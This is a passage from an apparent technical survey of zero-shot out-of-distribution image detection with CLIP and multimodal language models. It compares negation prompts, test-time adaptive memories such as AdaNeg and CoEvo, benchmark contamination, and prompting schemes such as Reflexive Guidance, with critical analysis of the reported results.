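The best evidence that learned prompts can act as a negation operator is that NegPrompt's prompts transfer to new class names. Li, Pang and colleagues trained the prompts on images from only 10% of the ImageNet-1k classes, then inserted the other class names into them. The average FPR95 rose only from 23.01% to 25.86%. Prompts that had just memorized the training classes would not transfer to hundreds of others. CLIPN also generalizes from the captions it learns from to class names.

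LSN's negative prompts do not seem to work by negating class names. When Nie and colleagues used only negative prompts on ImageNet-100, a prompt shared by all classes had an FPR95 of 81.27%, while separate prompts for each class had 21.94%. Removing the class names from the separate prompts barely changed the result (22.48%).

There is also a geometric reason to doubt that negation itself does the work. Suppose "no dog" were a perfect negation in CLIP's space, so that its cosine with an image fell steadily as the cosine with "dog" rose: $s^{\text{no}} = a - b\,s$, with $b$ positive. Then

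$$s^{\text{no}} - s = a - (1+b)\,s$$

and comparing the two texts would rank images exactly as the "dog" prompt alone does. If $a$ and $b$ were the same for every class, competing-to-win would give the same ranking as max-logit. Its FPR95 was in fact about 14 points lower than max-logit's on the same CLIP model, so the "no" vectors must contain something besides the reversed class. They could set a different cutoff for each class, or respond to the features of common lookalikes, such as tigers for the class "cat".

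The learned direction is therefore the better explanation of the detection results, although the evidence is indirect. It also fits NegPrompt's transfer to new classes. CLIP places the new class names in the same space as the old ones, so a shared prompt can shift each name toward nearby outsiders without representing "not". LSN's shared prompt failed, but this doesn't contradict the explanation, because LSN used the prompt without positive prompts and trained it with a different loss.

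### Models trained to handle negation

Several groups have retrained CLIP on negated captions for search and question answering. Alhamoud and colleagues generated about 70 million captions for the CC12M web dataset, using an object detector to check that the negated objects were absent. Fine-tuning on the full set, which includes multiple-choice examples, raised CLIP's multiple-choice accuracy on COCO from 39.2% to 54.4%. Fine-tuning on the negated captions alone raised its top-five search score on negated queries from 48.0% to 57.8%. But fine-tuning on the original CC12M captions raised that score to 54.5%, so most of the gain did not come from the negated captions.

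ConCLIP, an earlier attempt at such training, separates negated captions from ordinary ones, but Alhamoud and colleagues found that it maps "no dog" and "no car" to nearly the same point. In Sammani and colleagues' test on short queries, 30.7% of its top results were correct, compared with 44.9% for plain CLIP.

Among newer methods, *TNG-CLIP* (2025) creates negated captions during training instead of generating them in advance with a language model. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) changes the contrastive loss, and *Not Just What's There* (2026) keeps CLIP's weights fixed and learns how strongly to push a text away from what it negates. *HANCLIP* (2026) reports larger gains on questions that combine an affirmed and a negated object than on purely negated ones, which are the kind OOD detection needs.

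There appears to be no published test of whether these models detect OOD images better than plain CLIP. CLIPN is the closest, but its "no" encoder was built for detection, so its success doesn't show that better scores on negation benchmarks lead to better detection. The test would be easy to run on the fine-tuned models that keep CLIP's two encoders. One could give each model "a photo with no ⟨name⟩" for every ImageNet-1k class, apply CLIPN's two rules, and compare the result with MCM on the same model.

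## Adapting the score to a stream of unlabeled test images

NegLabel, by Jiang and colleagues, compares every image with the same 10,000 words. This works when the words happen to name what the OOD images show, as they do for iNaturalist's plants, but NegLabel still accepts 43.56% of the Textures images as in-distribution. A detector in use receives actual OOD images, so several methods store the vectors of test images that look OOD and compare later images with them. These methods need no labels, but an image's score depends on which images came before it.

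### AdaNeg's memory of test images

Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *AdaNeg*, add a memory to NegLabel. It has a row of slots for each ID name and each negative label, and all the slots start empty. For each test image, AdaNeg first computes the NegLabel score $S(x)$, the share of the softmax probability that goes to the ID names. A threshold $\gamma$ and a gap $g$, both between 0 and 1, then determine where the image goes:

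- If $S(x) < \gamma - g\gamma$, AdaNeg treats the image as OOD and stores its vector under the negative label that fits it best.
- If $S(x) \ge \gamma + g(1-\gamma)$, AdaNeg treats the image as ID and stores its vector under the best ID name.
- Otherwise, AdaNeg does not store the image.

For example, if $\gamma$ and $g$ were both 0.5, the cutoffs would be 0.25 and 0.75. When a row is full, AdaNeg drops the vector with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly an image's probability is spread over the labels. This keeps the images with the clearest matches.

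Each label's prototype is then the average of its text vector and its stored image vectors, rescaled to length one. A label with no stored images keeps its text vector, so the detector starts out as plain NegLabel. The new score uses the NegLabel formula with these prototypes in place of the text vectors.

Stored images change the similarities a great deal, because CLIP's image vectors lie much closer to one another than to text vectors. Suppose the memory holds one photograph of moss under the label "moss", and that photograph has a cosine of 0.27 with the word. A new moss photograph has a cosine of 0.26 with the word and 0.80 with the stored photograph. Its cosine with the prototype is

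$$\frac{0.26 + 0.80}{\sqrt{2 + 2 \times 0.27}} \approx 0.67$$

The new photograph now matches the moss prototype far better than it could match any text vector. But a photograph of a dog, with cosines of 0.14 and 0.45, also has a cosine of 0.37 with the moss prototype. If the memory holds no dogs yet, that is higher than the photograph's best ID match, a cosine of 0.29 with the word "dog". The memory therefore needs ID images too, and until it has them, the detector can mistake ID images for OOD ones.

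These prototypes are the same for every test image. AdaNeg also builds separate prototypes for each image by giving more weight to the stored vectors that resemble that image. If the row for "plant" holds vectors from both ferns and cacti, their average resembles neither, but the prototype for a new fern image comes mostly from the fern vectors.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, point out that AdaNeg's final score is a linear combination of its own score and NegLabel's. In their comparison on the ImageNet-1k benchmark, the combined score has an average AUROC of 96.66% and an FPR95 of 18.92%, compared with 94.21% and 25.40% for NegLabel alone. Most of the gain is on SUN and Textures, while FPR95 on Places falls only from 35.59% to 34.34%. CSP, which does not adapt to test images, has a lower FPR95 (17.51%) but also a lower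 AUROC (95.76%).

AdaNeg's memory makes it roughly half as fast as NegLabel. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one graphics card, AdaNeg processed 504 images per second and NegLabel 962, a difference of about one millisecond per image.

### CoEvo updates the words as well

AdaNeg's memory changes during testing, but its list of negative words does not. The method that Tang and colleagues propose, CoEvo, updates both. It processes each image in five steps:

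1. It computes a text score $S_T$ with the NegLabel formula and an image score $S_V$ with the same formula and prototypes built from stored images. The preliminary score is $0.8\,S_T + 0.2\,S_V$.
2. It compares this score with a threshold $\delta$ and a margin $\gamma$. A score above $\delta + \gamma(1-\delta)$ counts as ID and one below $\delta(1-\gamma)$ as OOD. An image in between changes nothing.
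3. For an OOD image, it adds the five dictionary words closest to the image to the negative labels. For an ID image, it adds the five words farthest from the image.
4. It stores the image's vector with the ID class or negative label that fits best. Each row holds ten vectors.
5. It recomputes both scores and combines them with the weights reversed, as $0.2\,S_T + 0.8\,S_V$.

Tang and colleagues reverse the weights because the text is more reliable before the update and the stored images are more reliable after it. The image prototypes depend on the test image, as in AdaNeg. If $v$ is the test image's vector and $m_1, \dots, m_L$ are the vectors stored for one label, the prototype is

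$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{e^{-\beta(1 - v \cdot m_l)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{L} e^{-\beta(1 - v \cdot m_r)}}\, m_l$$

With the paper's value of $\beta = 5.5$, a stored image with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the test image gets nine times the weight of one with a similarity of 0.5.

CoEvo sets $\delta$ by splitting the scores seen so far into two groups, choosing the split that minimizes the sum of the two groups' variances. For example, it would split scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95 between 0.10 and 0.90. In Tang and colleagues' tests, this threshold did better than every fixed value from 0.1 to 0.9.

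When CoEvo starts from NegLabel's words, it has an average AUROC of 97.95% and an average FPR95 of 10.22% on the ImageNet-1k benchmark. AdaNeg's FPR95 is 18.92%, so CoEvo's is 8.7 percentage points lower, which Tang and colleagues describe as a 45.98% reduction. When CoEvo starts from CSP's words, its FPR95 is 10.94%. CoEvo processes 408 images per second, which is slower than AdaNeg.

Updating both the words and the images lowered FPR95 by more than the sum of the reductions from updating each alone. FPR95 was 24.97% with neither update, 21.77% with only the words updated, and 17.41% with only the images updated.

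Most of the benefit from updating the text probably comes from the words closest to OOD images. The farthest words probably add little, since Jiang and colleagues found that short lists of the most distant words provide almost no information. But using the closest words is risky. If CoEvo misclassifies a photograph of a daisy as OOD, the five closest words will probably describe daisies, and NegLabel's selection step had excluded such words to protect ID images. Every later daisy would then score lower.

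A confident mistake about an image is also hard to correct in that image's final score. CoEvo stores the image before computing the score, so the image's own vector becomes part of the prototype it is compared with. The vector's cosine with itself is 1, which gives it by far the largest weight in the prototype.

### OODD's dictionary

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, use a simpler rule for choosing which images to store. Their method is mainly for classifiers trained on labeled ID images, so in that form it is not zero-shot. It measures an image's similarity to a dictionary of ID training features and keeps the test images with the lowest similarity in a queue of fixed size, 2,048 for ImageNet-1k. A new image enters the queue only if it scores lower than the highest-scoring image there. With $z$ as the test image's feature vector, the final score is

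$$S(x) = \cos\left(z, k^{\text{id}}_{(K)}\right) - \cos\left(z, k^{\text{ood}}_{(5)}\right)$$

where $k^{\text{id}}_{(K)}$ is the $K$-th most similar entry in the ID dictionary and $k^{\text{ood}}_{(5)}$ the fifth most similar in the OOD dictionary. To stabilize the early scores, Yang and colleagues start the OOD dictionary with random crops of training images that the classifier finds hard to recognize.

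The queue accounts for nearly all the gain. With a 200-class subset of ImageNet as ID, the method's FPR95 on far-OOD images was 30.35% without any of its additions, 21.47% with only the queue, and 20.89% with all of them.

Yang and colleagues also added the OOD dictionary to CLIP-based scores. On the ImageNet-1k benchmark, it lowered the average FPR95 over the four sets from 42.74% to 24.79% for MCM and from 25.40% to 18.79% for NegLabel. MCM with the dictionary is therefore slightly better than NegLabel alone, and NegLabel with the dictionary is about as good as AdaNeg. However, MCM's AUROC on Places fell from 89.77% to 87.10%.

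### The modality-gap argument

Hu and colleagues give a different reason to use test images. MCM and NegLabel use the text vector of a class name as the prototype for images of that class, but CLIP's image and text vectors occupy different regions of the shared space, a mismatch known as the modality gap. Because of this gap, they argue, a text vector represents a class of images poorly, and better prompts or word lists can't fix that.

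Their derivation starts from a user who has labeled images. Let $z_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $y_i$ its label. The best prototypes $w_y$, all of length one, minimize the softmax loss

$$-\sum_i \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot w_{y_i}/\kappa}}{\sum_{y} e^{z_i \cdot w_y/\kappa}}$$

Let $\pi_{iy}$ be the probability that the softmax with these prototypes gives to class $y$ for image $i$. Setting the gradient to zero, subject to the length constraint, gives

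$$w_y \propto \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} (1 - \pi_{iy})\, z_i \;-\; \sum_{i:\, y_i \ne y} \pi_{iy}\, z_i$$

Each image of class $y$ pulls the prototype toward itself, more strongly when the classifier gives $y$ a lower probability. Each image of another class pushes the prototype away in proportion to the probability the classifier gives $y$ for that image. The best prototype is therefore a weighted sum of image vectors, so it lies in their span $\mathcal{S}$, the set of all such sums.

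A text vector $r$ may have a part outside $\mathcal{S}$. Let $r_{\mathcal{S}}$ be its projection onto $\mathcal{S}$. Only this part contributes to the dot product with $w$, so $r \cdot w \le \lVert r_{\mathcal{S}} \rVert$, and

$$\lVert r - w \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\, r \cdot w \ge 2\left(1 - \lVert r_{\mathcal{S}} \rVert\right)$$

For example, if the projection has length 0.8, the text vector is at least 0.63 away from the best prototype. Hu and colleagues conclude that text prototypes are generally suboptimal unless they lie in the span of the image vectors.

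The proof of this bound is correct, but the bound is of little use for CLIP. CLIP-B/16 vectors have 512 dimensions, so 512 images in general position span the whole space, and ImageNet has over a million training images. Unless image vectors are confined to a smaller subspace, $r_{\mathcal{S}}$ equals $r$ and the bound is zero. A text vector can still be far from the best prototype, but this theorem doesn't prove that it is.

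The part of $r$ outside $\mathcal{S}$ also has zero dot product with images in $\mathcal{S}$, so it affects their scores only by taking up part of the text vector's length, which shrinks that class's cosines. If the cosines shrank by the same factor for every class, the effect would be the same as changing the temperature.

A large distance between the regions also does not necessarily hurt detection. If every text vector were the ideal prototype plus the same offset, the offset would add the same amount to all of an image's similarities. The softmax in MCM or NegLabel would cancel that amount, so only errors that differ between classes affect these two scores.

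Such errors do exist. A linear probe on CLIP-L/14's image vectors is about 11 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than zero-shot classification with class names. Both use the same image vectors, so the difference comes from the text prototypes. This supports Hu and colleagues' conclusion better than their theorem does, although the probe needs labeled images and its class vectors can have any length.

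### Learning prototypes from the stream

A zero-shot user has no labeled images, so Hu and colleagues use CLIP's own predictions as labels. Their prototypes start as the text vectors of the ID names and of NegLabel's 10,000 words, and they adjust these as images arrive. An image with a NegLabel score of at least 0.95 updates the ID prototypes, one with a score of at most 0.05 updates the negative prototypes, and images with scores in between update neither.

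Let $P_y$ be the probability that the text-based softmax gives to class $y$ and $\pi_y$ the probability under the current prototypes. One step of gradient descent gives

$$w_y \leftarrow \text{normalize}\left(w_y + \frac{\eta}{\kappa}\,(P_y - \pi_y)\, z\right)$$

A prototype moves toward an image if the text features give its class a higher probability than the current prototypes do, and away from the image if they give it a lower one. The step size is $\eta = 0.1/\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the number of images that have updated the same group of prototypes, and $\kappa$ is 0.05. An image can move a prototype by at most $\eta/\kappa$, which is 2 for the first image, or twice the prototype's length, and 0.02 for the 10,000th. The final score is the NegLabel formula with the updated prototypes.

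Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that the average loss approaches that of the best fixed prototypes as the stream grows, but it wrongly assumes that rescaling vectors to length one never moves two points farther apart. That holds for projection onto convex sets but not onto a sphere. On a line, for example, rescaling moves 0.1 and −0.1 to 1 and −1. Even a valid proof would not guarantee better detection, because the loss measures agreement with CLIP's guesses.

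On the ImageNet-1k benchmark, the method averages an AUROC of 97.75% and an FPR95 of 12.79% over ten runs. Its update takes about 0.45 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.69 for AdaNeg, not counting CLIP's encoder. A version that uses only the ID names, with MCM to select the images, has an FPR95 of 30.48%, compared with 43.93% for MCM. Because this version has no negative labels, the improvement comes from adjusting the ID prototypes alone. On Places, however, this version lowers AUROC from 90.31% to 88.61%.

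### What the gains on the benchmark mean

Many images in the benchmark's OOD sets show an ImageNet class. The second column of the table gives the estimated FPR95 of a perfect detector, which accepts 95% of the images with an ID object and rejects every image without one. The estimates use the contamination rates that Bitterwolf and colleagues found for three of the sets and the 26.2% rate that Ansari and colleagues found for SUN. The other columns give reported FPR95.

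| OOD set | Perfect detector | NegLabel | NegLabel with OODD | AdaNeg | Hu and colleagues | CoEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.4% | 1.91% | 0.85% | 0.59% | 0.50% | 0.53% |
| SUN | 24.9% | 20.53% | 12.94% | 9.50% | 5.00% | 4.42% |
| Places | 56.5% | 35.59% | 30.68% | 34.34% | 28.55% | 23.51% |
| Textures | 24.3% | 43.56% | 30.67% | 31.27% | 17.12% | 12.42% |
| Average | 27.0% | 25.40% | 18.79% | 18.92% | 12.79% | 10.22% |

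Every detector in the table has a lower average than a perfect detector would. The gap is too large for errors in the estimated contamination rates and small, easily missed ID objects to explain all of it. To reach 4.42% on SUN, CoEvo must reject about four fifths of the SUN images that belong to an ImageNet class.

Methods that learn from the stream can get these images "right" by comparing them with earlier ones. Once the memory holds a few hundred images of fields, the detector rejects a field with a bale of hay in it, whether or not "hay" is on the ID list. The memory captures what the photographs in a collection have in common, as well as which classes are missing from the list. Part of the large improvement on SUN, Places and Textures therefore probably comes from recognizing the dataset.

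The OpenOOD benchmark, whose near-OOD group is NINCO and SSB-hard, gives a somewhat cleaner comparison.

| Method | FPR95, near-OOD | AUROC, near-OOD | FPR95, far-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 79.02% | 60.11% | 68.54% | 84.77% |
| NegLabel | 69.45% | 75.18% | 23.73% | 94.85% |
| CSP | 73.14% | 74.88% | 21.52% | 95.87% |
| AdaNeg | 67.51% | 76.70% | 17.31% | 96.43% |
| CoEvo | 64.64% | 75.37% | 15.24% | 96.50% |
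| Hu and colleagues | 52.86% | 85.80% | 13.22% | 97.67% |

AdaNeg and CoEvo barely improve on NegLabel's near-OOD AUROC. We would expect this if the text-based score makes confident mistakes on near-OOD images. Suppose "malamute" is an in-distribution class and "husky" is not. A husky that scores high goes into the memory as a malamute, and the next husky matches the malamute prototype even better.

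Hu and colleagues' method does much better, although it selects images with the same NegLabel score. On NINCO, the hand-checked set, its FPR95 is 50.60%, against 60.10% for AdaNeg. The advantage may come from its soft labels, which let one image adjust the prototypes of several similar classes at once, but the experiments don't isolate their effect.

### When OOD images are rare or arrive in blocks

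In the usual benchmark, the stream contains 50,000 ID images mixed in random order with 5,640 to 10,000 OOD images from a single collection. AdaNeg also starts with an empty memory for each OOD dataset, so it benefits from information about when the kind of OOD image changes. A real stream would not include that information, and its OOD images might be much rarer and more varied.

Tang and colleagues varied the mixture, with ImageNet-1k as ID and SUN as OOD. The table gives FPR95.

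| ID images : OOD images | NegLabel | CSP | AdaNeg | CoEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 10,000 | 23.00% | 20.00% | 28.00% | 17.00% |
| 1,000 : 10,000 | 20.50% | 18.00% | 14.00% | 6.70% |
| 10,000 : 10,000 | 21.55% | 16.78% | 8.01% | 5.27% |
| 10,000 : 1,000 | 25.92% | 19.50% | 10.08% | 5.76% |
| 10,000 : 100 | 19.69% | 17.95% | 17.40% | 14.77% |

Adaptation helps most when both kinds of image are plentiful. With only 100 OOD images, AdaNeg's lead over NegLabel shrinks from 13.5 points to 2.3, and AdaNeg is about as good as CSP. With only 100 ID images, AdaNeg does worse than NegLabel. This fits the moss example, because 100 images spread over 1,000 classes leave most classes without a stored photograph. But the gap between the two methods is only five images, so it could be chance.

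Tang and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of OOD images accepted, but these figures appear to use the opposite convention. The last row has 100 OOD images, so the share accepted would be a whole percentage, yet the row contains 19.69% and 17.95%. The first row, with 100 ID images, contains only whole numbers. The table therefore seems to give the share of ID images rejected when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD images. Their main results may use the same convention, but either way a perfect detector would do worse than CoEvo on SUN, Places and Textures.

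In the last row, where OOD images are rare, CoEvo rejects 1,477 of 10,000 ID images to catch 95 of 100 OOD images, so about 94% of the images it rejects are ID. The threshold depends on the five hardest OOD images, which makes the differences between methods in this row uncertain.

The length of the stream seems to matter less. Tang and colleagues tested streams of 90 to 90,000 images, with five ID images for every four from SUN. CoEvo's FPR95 stayed between 4.00% and 6.44%, and AdaNeg's between 8.82% and 12.00%. The 90-image result is weak evidence about learning over time, since CoEvo uses batches of 128 and all 90 images fit in one batch.

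Yang and colleagues mixed 10,000 ID images with 100 from OpenImage-O and tracked AUROC over the first ten batches. When the OOD dictionary started empty, AUROC fluctuated more at first but later settled at about the same level as with the other starting dictionaries.

Yang and colleagues, one of two groups that let the OOD images change over time, used CIFAR-100 as ID and presented Textures, Places and house numbers (SVHN) in sequence. The average FPR95 was between 35.87% and 37.93% across the three orders they tried, compared with 55.34% without the dictionary. The order mattered for individual sets. SVHN had an FPR95 of 8.12% when it came first and 18.68% when it came last, and Textures went from 35.33% to 45.42%. The queue keeps the lowest-scoring images indefinitely, so images from an earlier set can take up space needed for the current one.

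When Hu and colleagues ran the four OOD sets of the ImageNet-1k benchmark in four different orders without resetting the prototypes, the average FPR95 stayed between 12.60% and 13.50%. It was 13.28% with all the ID images first, 13.75% with all the OOD images first, and 12.79% in random order. These results show that their method is stable under reordering. Their tables also show a large lead over AdaNeg in these tests, but AdaNeg's row repeats its figures from the standard test, so it is unclear whether AdaNeg is stable too.

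One likely reason for this stability is that the rule for selecting images never changes. Hu and colleagues' method and AdaNeg select images with the fixed NegLabel score, so a wrongly stored image can't change whether they treat a later image as ID or OOD. OODD also ranks images by a fixed score, their similarity to the ID dictionary, but its queue has limited space, so a wrongly stored image can keep a later one out. CoEvo's preliminary score depends on the updated words and images, so one error can lead to others.

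### Streams with no OOD images or with misleading ones

AUROC and FPR95 are undefined without OOD images, so the standard tests can't cover a stream of only ID images. Under OODD's selection rules, the queue would probably still fill up with the 2,048 most unusual ID images, and the detector would then score similar ID images lower. Yang and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they made the queue very large and more ID images entered it.

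CoEvo's threshold would also split a stream of only ID images into two groups. If their scores were 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99, the best split would fall between 0.80 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.80 and a margin of 0.1, the image at 0.70 would count as OOD. A wide margin makes this less likely, and Tang and colleagues found that wider margins also improved detection. AdaNeg and the method from Hu and colleagues use fixed cutoffs, so only ID images with very low NegLabel scores would enter the negative side. To measure this effect, one could run each method on ID images alone and count how many more it rejects at a fixed threshold as the stream goes on.

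An attacker who can submit images could also exploit the memory. To make a detector reject dogs, they could submit many photographs that have embeddings close to those of dogs but score as OOD, such as photographs of dog-shaped toys. To get an unlisted object accepted, they could submit pictures of it next to a listed one. If these score as ID, the unlisted object's features become part of a listed class's prototype. Under Hu and colleagues' step sizes, images at the start of the stream have the largest effect, so an attacker would do best to submit theirs early. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues test such an attack, though Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their update rule may do poorly on very noisy or adversarial streams.

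### Comparing detectors that use test images with those that don't

Using unlabeled test images is legitimate because a deployed detector receives them. But a table that ranks CoEvo above NegLabel compares methods that use different amounts of information. The same issue applies to OT-Detector, which solves a transport problem over a batch of test images, and to *ANTS*, which stores likely OOD images and has a multimodal language model describe them.

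Without the stream, NegLabel's FPR95 is 17 points lower than MCM's, but the difference shrinks to 6 points when both use OODD's dictionary. Test images can therefore provide a good share of the improvement that the word list gives MCM. CSP doesn't adapt to test images, yet its FPR95 of 17.51% is slightly better than AdaNeg's 18.92%. That ranking is uncertain, because Tang and colleagues' speed test reverses it, with 21.33% for CSP and 17.10% for AdaNeg on the same benchmark.

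The standard protocol also favors adaptive methods in how it sets the threshold. FPR95 sets it using scores from the entire stream, but a user has to choose a threshold in advance. Scores then shift as the memory fills, so the same image may be accepted early in the stream and rejected later. A fairer test would fix the threshold at the start, measure errors separately for early and late images, and include OOD images from several collections at once.

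## Multimodal language models as detectors of unfamiliar images

Every detector described so far compares an image vector with separate text vectors. A multimodal language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or the open model LLaVA, takes an image and a written prompt together and generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A user can give it the class list and ask whether any class fits the image, a question that CLIP can't answer directly. The model can also name an object that isn't on the list.

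Researchers use multimodal language models to detect unfamiliar images in two ways. Some ask the model directly whether an image is unfamiliar. Others have the model write labels or descriptions and then use a CLIP score for the detection, as Cao and colleagues did with a text-only model.

### Turning an answer into a score

An answer such as "none of these" is a decision, but AUROC and FPR95 need a graded score. The user can get one by asking the model to state its confidence as a number. If the token probabilities are available, the user can instead ask a yes-or-no question and take the probability of "yes". The user can also randomly sample several answers to the same question and count them, although ten samples allow only eleven different scores.

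These measures can disagree. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) treats token probabilities and stated confidence as separate signals to be combined. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) found that repeated answers can agree more when they are wrong, as Gemini's did for audio, and recommends checking the measure on a small labeled sample of each input type. Neither paper tests OOD detection.

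### Questions with the right answer removed

Deleting the correct option from a multiple-choice question about an image makes it much like an OOD detection problem. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) built 820 such questions from MMBench, a general test of multimodal models. They made 919 more by replacing the options with those of an unrelated question, and 356 by pairing a question with the wrong image.

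The main measure, dual accuracy, counts a success only if the model answers the original question correctly and declines the altered one. A model that always declines therefore scores zero. The model must also respond correctly to each question over several rounds, with the options in a different order each time. The table gives the results for the questions with the correct option removed. All the models date from 2023 or early 2024.

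| Model | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Dual accuracy, no hint | Dual accuracy, "None of the above" as an option | Dual accuracy, instruction to answer "None of the above" if every option is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.4% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| CogVLM-17B | 71.5% | 0.5% | 39.3% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3% | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4V | 80.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% |

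Without a hint, LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM almost always picked one of the wrong options, just as a zero-shot classifier does. A prompt that works for one model may fail for another. The extra option raised LLaVA-1.5's score by 38 points but lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B's by 23. CogVLM improved greatly with the option but barely with the instruction, although the two mean nearly the same thing.

GPT-4V did better when all the options were unrelated to the question (61.2% without a hint), which fits the usual finding that far-OOD images are easier to detect than near-OOD ones. Dual accuracy measures a single decision with no adjustable threshold, so these figures can't be compared with the AUROC of a CLIP score.

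### A stated confidence for every class

*Reflexive Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2024) made that comparison. Its prompt gives the model 200 ImageNet class names plus "none of these classes", and asks for a predicted class and, for every entry, a confidence from 0 to 100. It instructs the model to choose "none of these classes" if it is unsure or would need another label. The prompt then gives a list of rules and two sample answers, one for an ID image and one for an OOD image.

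The score is the largest softmax probability among the ID classes, computed from the stated confidences. Because the softmax has no temperature, it removes most of the variation between scores. A confidence of 60 for "canoe" and 40 for "none of these classes" gives a score of 0.999999998, practically the same as for 99 and 1.

Kim and colleagues tested 23,031 images, a quarter of the OpenOOD benchmark for this class list. The CLIP baseline is a ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-2B, and the other models date from 2024. "All OOD" pools five datasets, and more than half of its images come from SSB-hard.

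| Model | Usable answers | AUROC, NINCO | AUROC, SSB-hard | AUROC, iNaturalist | AUROC, all OOD | FPR95, all OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP baseline | 100% | 85.31% | 78.36% | 92.49% | 83.54% | 61.42% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 85.49% | 92.08% | 81.41% | 97.58% | 88.50% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.92% | 89.03% | 77.40% | 97.73% | 85.74% | 32.97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.39% | 72.18% | 58.09% | 94.93% | 73.69% | 49.01% |
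| InternVL2-76B (open) | 97.36% | 72.27% | 62.39% | 95.57% | 74.14% | 100% |

GPT-4o beat the CLIP baseline on every set, with an FPR95 of 22.30% on NINCO against 62.27% for CLIP. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and InternVL2-76B beat CLIP on iNaturalist but did much worse on the near-OOD sets. The baseline is a small CLIP model, and the comparison includes no method that uses negative labels, so the results don't show whether GPT-4o beats the best CLIP-based detectors.

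### Scores with only two values

InternVL2-76B has an AUROC of 95.57% on iNaturalist, even though its FPR95 is 100%, the worst possible value. Kim and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the model's scores, which are nearly all 0 or 100.

Suppose a score takes only two values. Let $t$ be the share of ID images that get the high value, and $f$ the share of OOD images that do. If ties count as half, then

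$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + t - f}{2}$$

FPR95 equals $f$ if $t$ is at least 95%. If $t$ is lower, the threshold has to drop to the low value to accept 95% of the ID images, and the detector then accepts every image.

The published figures fit this model almost exactly. In a smaller run on 4,170 images, InternVL2-76B's AUROC of 96.43% and FPR95 of 2.20% on iNaturalist give $t = 95.06\%$. The other four OOD sets give the same $t$ to within 0.01 points. With about 400 ID images in that run, rejecting one more would have raised FPR95 from 2.20% to 100%. In the larger run, $t$ evidently fell just below 95%. For models that answer this way, $t$ and $f$ are more informative than FPR95, and the user can't move the threshold to accept more ID images.

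### Refusals and unusable answers

Kim and colleagues computed all scores from usable answers only. GPT-4o gave no usable answer for 14.51% of the images, mostly because it replied that it couldn't identify the image. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied this way for 2,550 images and assigned 1,940 others to classes that weren't on the list. In 1,558 cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted one class but gave another the highest confidence. Qwen-VL-Chat gave usable answers for less than 1% of the images, so Kim and colleagues left it out of the main comparison.

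Some of the missing answers are safety refusals. SSB-hard has classes such as "undies" and "uzi", and all three commercial models declined to classify some of these images, while the open models classified them.

A model could score better if it skips the hard images. On the images that GPT-4o answered, the CLIP baseline's AUROC rose only from 83.54% to 84.32%, so skipping explains little of GPT-4o's lead. On the 5,707 images that all the compared models answered, GPT-4o still led CLIP, with an AUROC of 86.44% against 81.69%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's lead over CLIP shrank to 0.4 points.

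If a deployed detector rejected the images that GPT-4o left unanswered, it would reject about one ID image in seven before applying any threshold, since the failures occurred at similar rates across the datasets. It could therefore never accept 95% of the ID images. The problem was worse on the tiny images of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, where GPT-4o reached an AUROC of 98.26%, against 95.98% for CLIP, but answered only 66.42% of the queries.

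### Labels that the model proposes for itself

Open models in particular tend to choose something from the list. InternVL2-26B classified only 26.88% of the OOD images as "none of these classes". Reflexive Guidance, the method that gives the paper its name, addresses this in two stages:

1. The model receives the image and suggests 20 class names that look similar to it and 20 that look different or belong to another domain. The prompt forbids the ID names.
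2. The model receives the original classification prompt again, with the suggested names added to the list.

InternVL2-26B first answered "baseball player" for a photograph of a softball player, an OOD class. Its own suggestions included "softball player", and it then chose that. The table shows results on the 4,170-image sample, with all OOD sets pooled. "FPR90" is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 90% of ID images.

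| Model (2024) | AUROC, one stage | AUROC, two stages | FPR95, one stage | FPR95, two stages | FPR90, one stage | FPR90, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 63.11% | 93.19% | 73.12% | 10.27% | 73.12% | 10.24% |
| InternVL2-76B | 75.30% | 90.60% | 44.46% | 64.36% | 44.46% | 8.92% |
| GPT-4o | 89.85% | 94.61% | 19.34% | 25.66% | 15.62% | 4.02% |

AUROC rose for all three models, with the largest gains on near-OOD images. The image matters, because labels that GPT-4o wrote from the class names alone raised InternVL2-26B's AUROC to only 65.88%.

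FPR95 got worse for the two stronger models because some of their suggestions fit ID images better than the official names did. GPT-4o labeled a canoe photograph "kayaking gear" and the inside of a grand piano "grand piano mechanism". Kim and colleagues blame ambiguous or inaccurate ImageNet labels and argue that this isn't a negative effect of the method. Some of the labels are poor, but a user who wants every photograph with a canoe in it would still lose that one. The same problem occurred in ZOC when "coffee" took probability away from "espresso". The method removes a suggestion only if it is spelled exactly like an ID name, so a check for overlap in meaning, like the one Ansari and colleagues run on negative labels, might recover some of these images.

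### ANTS describes the images that look OOD

*ANTS* uses the multimodal model only to write text. Like the adaptive methods of the previous section, it learns from the test stream, but it turns stored images into sentences instead of averaging their vectors. The model is LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 2023, and the procedure has four steps:

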